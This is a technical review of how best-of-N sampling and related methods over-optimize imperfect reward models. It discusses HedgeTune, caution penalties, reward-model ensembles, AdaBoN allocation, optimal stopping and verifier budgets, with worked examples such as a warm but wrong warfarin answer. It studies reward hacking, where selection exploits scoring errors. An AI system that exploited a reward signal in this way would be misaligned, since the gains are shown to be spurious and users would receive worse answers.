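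A measured curve of quality against N doesn't show what happens beyond the largest N tested. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that for any such curve, a slightly different true reward would produce almost the same curve over the measured range, yet at larger N average quality would fall back to no better than that of a random response. The two true rewards differ only on a tiny share of top-scoring responses, which rarely appear in batches of the measured size.

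### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the N at which drawing more samples stops helping:

1. Collect responses from the base model, with the reward model's score and the true reward for each.
2. Convert each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
3. Treat N as a continuous number, find the value that makes the expression below equal zero, and round it.

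∫₀¹ (true reward at u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du

The middle factor is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. For N = 16, the boundary is at the 94th percentile. Raising N slightly makes the system return responses above the boundary more often and those below it less often. At the turning point, the gain from one group cancels the loss from the other.

In an example from the paper, true reward peaks at 1 around the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The average true reward from best-of-N is then 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.27 with 100.

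The calculation takes little compute, but HedgeTune needs samples of true reward. People have to label responses, or a stronger model has to judge them, in which case the resulting N is the best one according to that model. A developer who has labeled batches can also calculate the success rate for every smaller N directly. This is safer because HedgeTune finds any turning point, including a minimum, so if quality falls and then rises as N increases, it returns the worst N.

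Using the same N for every prompt is also a compromise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* presents a theory in which the point at which wrong answers overtake right ones depends on each prompt's score distribution.

### Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, favoring high scores. The chance of returning a response is proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every response is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

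For the warfarin question, the overall-preference model gave 1.9 to answer D, which was friendly but wrong, and 1.6 to the careful answer B. With λ = 1, soft best-of-N returns D 54% of the time and B 40%. The other 6% of the time, it returns the refusal or the full dosing schedule, neither of which ordinary best-of-4 would return from this batch. With λ = 5, it returns D 82% of the time.

The developer still has to generate all N samples. With λ = 0, the method returns one of them at random, which is no better than drawing a single response. Soft selection therefore makes most sense when something else has already fixed N. Choosing λ also requires true-reward samples, because the best value is the one at which a higher score within a batch no longer goes with higher quality among the responses likely to be returned. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their guarantee of a single turning point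 doesn't cover soft best-of-N, and that simple estimates of the best λ can be numerically unstable.

Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a response, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. With an average of 16 samples, the returned response scores at the 93.8th percentile on average, compared with the 94.1st for best-of-N with exactly 16.

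Best-of-Poisson is mostly of theoretical interest. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it almost exactly matches the ideal result of RLHF training with a penalty on distance from the base model. For the same average score, its distance from the base model exceeds the ideal by at most 0.007. A developer could use it to preview different penalty strengths without training a new model for each. It offers no extra protection against the reward model's errors, and in the experiments true reward rose and fell much as it did with best-of-N.

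### The test with 800 prompts

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the best ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% on their measure of true reward, starting at around 50 samples.

The more realistic test used 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. The proxy reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference labels from the gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong.

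In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, and a well-chosen N or λ kept it at its peak. In others, the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, so the best policy was to ignore the score and return a random response. Khalaf and colleagues present these results as plots and don't say how large the improvement was. The test shows that the adjustment works when over-optimization occurs, but the proxies were tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how often a modern reward model would need the adjustment.

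Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the approach improves little on standard best-of-N. They suggest this is because best-of-N already stays close to the base model unless N is enormous. Stopping at the peak also can't make the peak any higher.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues try to raise the peak itself. A reward model tends to be least reliable on responses unlike those it learned from, and a large batch contains more of these. Their method, called caution, estimates how unusual each response is and lowers its score accordingly:

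1. Sample responses from the base model to a set of ordinary prompts. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run these through the early layers of the reward model and record the features those layers compute.
3. Train a separate, smaller network to predict the features.
4. When choosing among new responses, measure the network's squared prediction error on each one and subtract a multiple of it from the score.

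The network predicts well only on responses like those it was trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar response. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used prediction error for the opposite purpose, rewarding it so that a system explores new situations. Measuring the error adds computation of the same order as scoring the response.

The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was OASST, the 2023 model that also did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests. The prediction network learned only from answers to GSM8K's school math problems. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at 512 samples.

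| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline in accuracy and raises peak accuracy by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily with N, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak. Their reported gain of 15.5% compares the new method at its best N with the old one at its worst. At 512 samples, the gap between the two methods is 9.6 points, which is still large.

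Part of that gain may come from formatting. The instructions required the model to put its final answer after a particular marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out. A short program that discards responses without the marker might achieve some of the same improvement with very little computation.

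The method also needs labels to set the penalty's weight. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. Anything from 60% up worked about equally well, but the best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task. Larger prediction networks had about half the prediction error but did slightly worse at selection, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

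### When the penalty works better without the score

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the best method was to use the penalty without the reward model's score. With 512 samples per prompt, it selected a right answer for 22.1% of prompts, so at least that share of batches contained one. Selecting by the reward model's score alone found a right answer for 1.7%, so its highest scores steered the selection toward wrong answers on these tasks. Adding the score to the penalty halved the penalty's accuracy.

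This is weak evidence that the penalty can recognize correct reasoning. The prediction network was trained only on school math, and it favors answers that most resemble the base model's ordinary ones. Formatting may again explain part of the result. The comparison does show that a developer shouldn't use this score on such tasks, with or without a correction.

The reward model was still useful, since the penalty depends on its features. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. The reward model's early layers had evidently learned something useful about responses that was poorly used in the final score.

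Caution can't correct errors on familiar responses. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. Answer D's mistake doesn't fit that setting. If the base model often writes warm, tidy answers that allow a couple of tablets a day, the penalty for D will be small. A rare answer that is unusually good may get a large penalty.

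### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel some of their errors if the models overrate different responses. Taking the lowest score is stricter, since a response then needs a high score from every model. The invented scores below are for two of the earlier answers and a new one, answer E, which is a long list of general facts about back pain.

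| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: advises against, explains | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| D: warm, with an error | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| E: long and off the point | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Model 1 alone would return E. Both rules reject E because only one model overrates it, and both return D because all three models reward its tone.

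As Afrin and Shihab recount in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that ensembles could substantially reduce over-optimization, especially when the training labels were noisy. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their reward models had differed since pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, than when the models differed only in fine-tuning. Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some errors, and selection still exploited them.

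Afrin and Shihab give the arithmetic. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If n reward models each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of their scores has error variance σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n. As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ². In one set of tests, averaging four reward models from three families reduced error variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which no number of models would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

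The table applies this to the earlier example, in which score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. It gives the quality of the response chosen from 100, in standard deviations above the mean. A perfect selector would reach 2.51.

| Reward models averaged | Quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| One | 1.25 |
| Four, worth 1.5 independent models | 1.45 |
| Unlimited, with the same correlation | 1.54 |
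| Four, with independent errors | 1.90 |

The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model. They prove that random noise in such a reference model cannot be distinguished from an error that all the tested models share.

When all the models score a response highly, it may be good or they may all be overrating it, and the scores are the same either way. Disagreement reveals only the errors that averaging already reduces. To detect shared errors, a developer needs evidence other than the models' scores, and possibly a lot of it. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee on how much quality the selection could lose, but with 80 labeled prompts it was too loose to rule out any amount of loss. They estimate that a usefully precise guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

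### Newer evidence on ensembles

Afrin and Shihab's clearest test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very small language model wrote to each math problem. Selecting by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model's score, averaged over the five models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). No other rule clearly beat the plain average, including using the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the models by their measured errors.

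The base model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt and the test covered 120 prompts, so it could have missed real differences between the rules. But the result gives a developer little reason to choose anything more complex than an average. Using the lowest score also has the same drawback as it did with property scores, which is that an arbitrary constant in one model's scores can decide the result. If Model 2 scored everything 5 points lower, its scores would always be the lowest, and the other two models would have no influence.

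Averaging may help less in training than in best-of-N selection. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgment of four models, including the one being trained. Quality still collapsed late in training, as it had when the model was the only judge. Training can gradually move the model toward responses that all four judges overrate, whereas best-of-N can select such responses only if the base model already writes them.

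Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for ideal training with a penalty on distance from the base model. As a developer averages more independently trained reward models, the outcome approaches what their long-run average would produce, and the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of reward models. The outcome is as good as training on the true reward if that long-run average equals the true reward, but it converges on a biased preference if the reward models share a bias.

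Each added model requires more computation, since the developer has to train it and run it on every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions from earlier work that need less: several output heads on one shared network, several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters), or one model made by averaging the weights of several. One comparison found the adapters more effective against reward hacking than the extra heads. Duan and colleagues avoid the ensemble by using a single reward model that represents uncertainty about its own features. But ensemble members that share more of their weights are likely to have more errors in common, so the ensembles that need the least computation may give the least protection.

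### Preferences that the score never captured

If the developers asked raters only about helpfulness, the scores don't reflect how much safety should count. Averaging five models trained on those judgments gives a steadier estimate of helpfulness but still doesn't account for safety. A penalty for unfamiliar responses doesn't either, since the full dosing schedule may be an ordinary answer that the penalty wouldn't affect.

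The same is true when users want different things. If users split 60–40 between two answers in the batch, best-of-N suits only the 60%. Soft best-of-N with λ = 1 gives even fewer users the answer they prefer, 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It looks fairer because it returns the minority's choice 40% of the time, but it does so regardless of which answer each user wants.

Labels of true reward can include the missing quality, and HedgeTune would then account for it when choosing N. But N controls only how strongly the selection follows the existing score. If a pharmacist's labels show that higher scores go with more dangerous answers, HedgeTune can at best recommend drawing a single sample, and the developer would then get the careful answer only as often as the base model writes it. The developer would gain more by using the pharmacist's labels to train a reward model that scores safety.

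## Dividing a fixed number of samples among prompts

A developer can divide a fixed number of samples unevenly among prompts. With 10 prompts and 160 samples, an even split gives each prompt 16, but a prompt that nearly always gets a good answer on the first try gains little from the other 15. Moving those samples to other prompts can raise the highest scores there. Users benefit only if higher-scoring responses to those prompts are also better answers.

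### Spending each sample where it adds most

Let f₁(n) be the expected highest score among n samples for prompt 1, f₂(n) the same for prompt 2, and so on. The developer has T samples in total and looks for the numbers n₁, n₂, … that make this sum as large as possible:

f₁(n₁) + f₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = T

If the developer knows how each prompt's scores are distributed, a greedy rule finds the best division. It assigns samples one at a time, each to the prompt whose expected highest score would rise most. This works because each further sample for a prompt adds no more on average than the one before, so the rule can't miss a large gain that comes only after a small one. The gains never grow because a new sample helps only by beating the prompt's best score so far, which can't fall. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) prove this in *AdaBoN* for any score distribution with a finite average.

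The rule compares gains, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels out, but the spread of the scores does not. If one prompt's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the next sample for that prompt adds twice as much to the sum.

### AdaBoN

In practice, developers have to learn the distributions by sampling. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts and 50 samples, in which every response scores either 1 or 0. A response scores 1 with probability 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.05 on the hard one. With 25 samples each, the expected sum of the two best scores is:

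(1 − 0.05²⁵) + (1 − 0.95²⁵) = 1.72

The easy prompt is almost certain to succeed, while the hard one fails 28% of the time. If the developer instead draws 10 samples for each prompt, then gives the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has no success yet, the hard prompt gets 40 samples if it needs them. This lowers its failure rate to 13% and raises the sum to 1.87. A developer who knew both probabilities could reach 1.91 by drawing 2 samples for the easy prompt and 48 for the hard one.

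AdaBoN applies the same idea to ordinary reward model scores. In the main experiments, it divided 600 samples among five prompts, an average of 120 each.

1. Draw 90 trial samples for every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by centering a small normal curve on every trial score and averaging the curves.
3. Simulate further samples from that estimate to predict how much they would raise the prompt's best score so far.
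4. Hand out the remaining 150 samples with the greedy rule.

The language model runs only twice, and it can generate all the samples in each round in parallel.

Raman and colleagues tested 12 pairs of a language model and a reward model on 50 batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval. AdaBoN won a run if the best scores for the five prompts added up to more than those from an equal split. Its median win rate over the batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the pair. On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, one pair had a median of 0.49. For that pair, most score distributions had a long tail of low scores and few scores far above the typical one, so extra samples seldom raised any prompt's best score by much.

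A simpler rule, which divided the remaining samples in proportion to the spread of the trial scores, did no better than an equal split. AdaBoN also uses the best trial score, so it can give more samples to a prompt whose trial samples happened to score low.

AdaBoN has almost no advantage on individual prompts, where it did at least as well as the equal split only 51–52% of the time. This is because, if scores have no ties, the best of n samples beats the best of 120 others with probability n/(n + 120), which is 43% for 90 samples and 56% for 150. These average slightly under 50%, so moving samples between prompts lowers the average win rate unless the method responds to the trial scores. The batch's total score can still rise, because a large gain on one prompt can outweigh a small loss on another.

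Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN competes with equal splits that use 20% more samples. They calculate the chance that AdaBoN at least matches an equal split at each size from 1 to 240 samples per prompt, then add up these chances. The medians of these sums are between 148 and 153. But on a single prompt, 120 samples with no adaptive method would score over 130 on this measure, so the saving is probably smaller than 20%.

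Each of these comparisons used one reward model both to select the responses and to determine which method won, and no person compared the answers. The results show that AdaBoN meets its stated objective of finding higher scores with the same number of samples, but they don't show that users would prefer the responses it returns.

### Predicting the gain before sampling

AdaBoN uses three-quarters of its samples for the trial. The earlier *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a small predictor on the language model's internal features of the prompt. The predictor estimates how much each further sample would add, and the greedy rule uses those estimates.

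On ordinary chat prompts, the method matched the reward of an equal split with 0–10% fewer samples. Perfect predictions would have saved 15–25%. Damani and colleagues then built a test set from the tenth of prompts with the most varied scores and the tenth with the least varied, on which the method saved 25–40%. Both chat tests used the reward model's own scores to measure success, as the AdaBoN tests did.

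On programming problems, the method did worse than an equal split when the budget was large. The language model had no chance of solving about half of the problems, but the predictor sometimes predicted a 1% chance for one of these. The greedy rule would then draw over 160 samples for it before drawing a ninth for a problem with a 50% success rate. A variant grouped problems by predicted difficulty and gave every problem in a group the same number of samples. It avoided the loss because it treated impossible and nearly impossible problems alike.

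### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

Instead of fixing the total in advance, a developer can set a price for each sample and stop when the next one isn't worth it. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of the Pandora's Box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. If the score distribution is known and each sample costs c, the best rule is to stop once the highest score reaches the threshold τ that satisfies:

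average of max(score − τ, 0) = c

At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more sample equals the penalty for drawing it. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty is 0.01 points per sample. The threshold is then 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, and the developer draws 38 samples on average. If the standard deviation is 2 and the penalty stays the same, the average rises to about 70.

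Real score distributions are unknown and differ between prompts, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate each one's upper tail during sampling. They also convert scores to a common scale. If κ is the estimated 99th percentile for the prompt, a response with score v has an "acceptance rate" of:

min(1, 2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ))

A response with a score at the 99th percentile gets 100%, and one scoring a point lower gets 54%. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change these percentages, because κ shifts by the same amount.

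In tests with four language models and two reward models, this method reached the same acceptance rate as best-of-N with 15–35% fewer samples. It has to score each response before determining whether to generate another, so users may wait longer than with parallel sampling. The acceptance rate was calculated from the reward model's scores, not from users' decisions. The method puts scores on a common scale in the same way whether they are accurate or misleading for a given prompt.

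### How the reward model limits the gain from a better split

Suppose a developer has 200 samples to divide between two prompts. Quality and score are jointly normal, and each has the same spread on both prompts. The correlation between score and quality is 0.9 on one prompt and only 0.1 on the other. The table gives the total expected quality of the two selected responses, in standard deviations above the mean.

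| Correlations | Split | Total true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 and 100 | 2.51 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | about 175 and 25 (the best possible) | 2.63 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 100 and 100 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | about 125 and 75 (the best possible) | 3.53 |

The best split adds 0.12 to the total, while raising the weaker correlation to 0.5 adds 1.00 with the split unchanged. A method that uses only scores couldn't find the better split, because the two prompts have the same score distribution. The next sample appears equally valuable on both, so the greedy rule divides the 200 samples evenly.

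The result can be worse when errors widen the spread of the scores. Suppose each score is the response's quality plus an independent error, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts. For the scores to have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with quality, their standard deviations must be 1.1 and 10. The greedy rule then draws about 25 samples for the prompt where the score is accurate and 175 for the one where it is nearly useless, the reverse of the best split. The greedy split maximizes the total score, but its total true quality is only 2.04, compared with 2.51 for an equal split.

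Prompts whose scores vary widely get more samples because the highest of many scores rises with the spread, whatever causes it. The extra samples are useful when some answers are excellent and others poor. If the answers are equally good and their scores differ because of formatting, the extra samples only find the formatting that the reward model overrates most.

Labels of true quality can correct this. In the example, one extra point of score predicts 0.81 points of quality on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. Multiplying each prompt's scores by its number gives standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.1, and the greedy rule then finds the best split. A developer can't label responses to every new prompt but could estimate the multiplier for each kind of prompt, such as medical questions or stories. The multipliers could plausibly differ a lot between kinds, since one Skywork reward model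 did well on RewardBench 2 but barely beat guessing on stories.

### Why the hardest prompts should often get nothing

For tasks with right and wrong answers, samples can be divided according to how difficult each prompt is. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers that vary the computation spent on each prompt and found at least 13 that give the hardest prompts the most attempts. It then tested such rules by replaying stored samples from earlier projects, so that every rule drew from the same responses.

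If a language model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the attempt after k earlier ones adds this much to the chance of at least one success:

p × (1 − p)ᵏ

The gain is small when p is tiny, because the attempt will probably fail, and also when p is large, because an earlier attempt probably succeeded. It is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). With r = −log(1 − p), the best number of attempts is approximately:

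max(0, log(r/λ) / r)

The developer sets λ so that the attempts add up to the total available, and a larger total means a smaller λ. The table uses two values of λ.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts with a small total (λ = 0.05) | Attempts with a larger total (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 35 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 |

The best allocation gives harder problems more attempts up to a point, then fewer. That point depends on how many attempts the developer can make. Bae traces this principle to older work on search theory and crowdsourcing.

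The next table shows how much of the possible gain was achieved by the best published rule for giving harder problems more attempts, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. It gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, up to a cap. A problem with a 50% success rate gets 5 attempts, while one with a 1% rate would need 299. Bae supplied the true success rates, so errors in estimating difficulty did not affect the results.

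| Problems and language model | Average success per attempt | Largest possible gain over an equal split | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

These figures measure coverage, which treats a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The rule works when there are many attempts relative to the difficulty of the problems. Bae estimates that many of the surveyed papers tested it under those conditions, where it was probably close to the best choice.

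### What a developer has to know about the prompts

If a program can check each answer, the developer can stop working on a problem once it is solved. The simplest policy is round-robin, which gives every unsolved problem one attempt, then starts again. Bae compared it with three standard policies that favor the problems most likely to be solved. One of these, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each problem based on the current evidence, then tries the problem with the highest rate.

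Without prior information about individual problems, no policy beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points. The policies did much better when they started from a similar language model's past success rates on the same problems. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, using these rates raised the share of problems solved from about 14% to 27%. All three policies gained about the same amount, so having the rates mattered far more than the choice of policy.

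Bae then added noise to the past success rates to see how accurate they had to be. When the noisy rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true rates, Thompson sampling gained 12.2 points on the Pythia-1.4B problems. The gain fell to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.67 and to 0.6 points at 0.42, and at 0.29 Thompson sampling lost 0.8 points.

Methods that used less compute to estimate difficulty mostly gave too little information. Strong language models rated the problems' difficulty from their text, but the ratings correlated at only 0.36–0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates and added at most 1.7 points. Drawing test samples from a smaller model lost 1.7–4.2 points, because that model failed on almost every problem and its samples used part of the sampling budget.

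Using past results to allocate samples can also hurt performance on easy problem sets. In new samples from Qwen2.5 models, Thompson sampling scored up to 4.2 points below round-robin on a set where round-robin already solved 91% of the problems, because inaccurate information from past results kept attempts away from the few hard problems left. Mixing this information with the average success rate for all problems removed most of the loss but also reduced the gain on harder sets.

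Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, are more optimistic about predicting the difficulty of new problems. Their small predictor learns from the record of a language model's reinforcement learning and can then estimate the difficulty of problems outside that record. Dividing attempts according to its estimates reduced inference compute by up to 36.4% without lowering performance. Unlike the text-based ratings in Bae's tests, the predictor had a long record of results from the model it was predicting. Both studies used tasks with checkable answers, so neither shows that a developer could predict which chat prompts would benefit from more samples.

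### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The gain from using past results depends on a reliable checker. Bae used Thompson sampling with past success rates, and the table shows how many points this gained over round-robin as the checker accepted more wrong answers. The average was again 16 attempts per problem.

| Problems and language model | No errors | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 2% accepted | 5% accepted |
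|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

A 5% error rate is high here because these language models are right in only 1–9% of attempts, and a problem leaves the pool once the checker accepts any answer to it. With Pythia-1.4B and round-robin, 79% of the problems left the pool with a wrong answer and 13% with a right one. Almost every problem left before the attempts ran out, whatever order the policy tried them in.

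Rejecting correct answers did much less damage. When the checker rejected 20% of them, the gain stayed about the same or grew. If the checker's error rates are the same on all problems, the best order still starts with the problem most likely to produce a correct answer, but following that order helps less.

### Tests with stored reward models

Bae repeated the test with actual reward models as checkers, using stored scores for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The problems came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Bae kept only those that Llama solved less than 30% of the time. The checker accepted an answer if its score passed a threshold, which Bae set so that 1% or 5% of wrong answers would be accepted. With 16 attempts per problem, round-robin with a perfect checker already solved at least 90% of the problems, so the main test allowed only 2 attempts per problem.

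The table shows the results at the 5% setting. The Qwen model is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution.

| Problems | Checker | Solved by round-robin | Wrong answers accepted | Change from using past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Perfect | 25.6% | 0% | +2.5 points |
| MATH-500 | Qwen process reward model | 12.6% | 7.2% | +1.7 points |
| MATH-500 | InternLM2 reward model | 2.1% | 8.2% | +0.9 points |
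| GPQA | Perfect | 23.3% | 0% | −2.7 points |
| GPQA | ArmoRM | 1.0% | 7.8% | −0.5 points |

On MATH-500, replacing the Qwen model with a perfect checker would add 13 points under round-robin, while using past results to reallocate attempts added 1.7 points (95% interval −0.1 to 3.5). With 16 attempts, round-robin solved 97.7% of these problems with a perfect checker and 46.0% with the Qwen model. Using past results made no measurable difference with either.

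On GPQA, the past results weren't useful even with the perfect checker. They came from Llama-3.1-70B, and their rank correlation with the smaller model's success rates on these problems was only 0.22.

Most of the reward models could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On harder GPQA problems, those solved less than 20% of the time, nine reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one 44–52% of the time. On the corresponding MATH-500 problems, the Qwen model did so 76% of the time and the next best model 60%. At the 1% setting, keeping wrong answers out also meant rejecting nearly all the right ones. The Qwen model accepted 15% of the right answers on MATH-500, and the others accepted 2–3%.

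This test is harder to pass than best-of-N because Bae used one threshold for all the problems, even though scores from different prompts aren't comparable. A reward model could fail it even if it ranks the answers to each problem fairly well. For example, ArmoRM did no better than chance on the harder MATH-500 problems, but it clearly improved best-of-N accuracy on MATH in Huang and colleagues' tests. Differences in the problems and language models may also explain part of that contrast.

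### Scores instead of right and wrong answers

An appendix to Bae's paper covers scores that can take any value, which is the usual case for reward models. Suppose the expected shortfall from the best achievable score on prompt i after k samples is:

aᵢ + bᵢ / k^α

More samples can't reduce aᵢ, and bᵢ measures how much they can still improve the result for prompt i. If α is the same for every prompt, the best allocation gives each prompt samples in proportion to bᵢ^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1, a prompt whose b is four times as large as another's gets twice as many samples. For these two prompts, the best allocation makes the reducible part of the total shortfall 10% smaller than an equal split does.

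The saving depends on how unequal the b values are, and doesn't change if every b doubles or if the developer doubles the number of samples. Bae found the same contrast in one set of stored answers to MATH problems, but for only one of two reward models. When success meant a correct answer, average difficulty best predicted how much reallocation could help. When success meant a high reward model score, variation in b between problems was the better predictor for one reward model. Average difficulty was more strongly associated with the benefit for the other, although variation still mattered.

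The possible gain also varied widely. The best allocation improved on an equal split by about 1% for GPT-4o-mini's answers to GSM8K problems and by 15–19% for the MATH answers. These percentages are possible gains in reward model score. Errors in that score can increase b just as real differences in quality can, so the answers themselves might not improve.

Bae limits the paper's conclusions to recurring problems in math, code and formal proofs whose answers a program can check. The language models had at most 70 billion parameters, and Bae makes no claim about new user questions, learned checkers or open-ended writing. The warfarin question falls outside this scope, and for a batch of such questions the evidence gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate method to an equal split of samples.

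### Sampling against verifying

A developer can also use part of the budget to check answers more carefully. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) counts each call to a judge model the same as generating an answer, so a budget of 160 allows 80 answers with one judgment each, or 16 answers with nine judgments each.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses between such plans using a small labeled pilot, typically 8–64 answers to each of a set of practice tasks. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an answer and a the chance that the answer is both accepted and correct. If the system returns a random accepted answer, it succeeds with probability:

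(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More samples bring the second factor closer to 1, but success can't exceed a/s, the same ceiling as for the earlier accept-or-reject checker. More judgments can raise or lower that ceiling. A majority vote of nine judges lowers it if the vote multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones.

On MATH-500, a vote of nine judges raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models in the pool, so polling more judges mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones. With 16 answers per question, success rose by 3.3 points.

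The best division therefore depended on the task. The table shows how far three approaches fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over several budgets.

| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine judgments per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| SPLIT | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

In all of Iyengar's tests, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. For software engineering tasks, the best amount of checking also depended on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, rejecting answers that a judge rated below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the system had no other answer to return.

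SPLIT needs to account for how the judges' accuracy varies between tasks. When Iyengar used one average accuracy for all GPQA questions, the formula predicted a gain of 7.3 points from nine judgments with 16 answers, more than twice the actual 3.3. The formula gave the right figure when it used each practice question's own rates. The average over prompts was misleading for the same reason as in the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1.

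Iyengar also tested moving samples between programming tasks during generation. The system stopped working on a task once a program passed the public tests, and used its remaining samples on unresolved tasks. This raised success by 0.56 points on average over a fixed plan. The gain was small partly because most tasks were too hard for any of the language models, and it depended on tests that rarely accepted wrong programs.

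The method requires answers that someone can label as right or wrong, and practice tasks that resemble the real ones. It also assumes that the answers to a task are independent, so near-duplicates could distort its results. If those conditions are met, a pilot can also show which checker to use, which can matter more than the number of judgments. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of reward models and judges succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing by judges' votes. On GPQA, the combined score succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judgment per answer.
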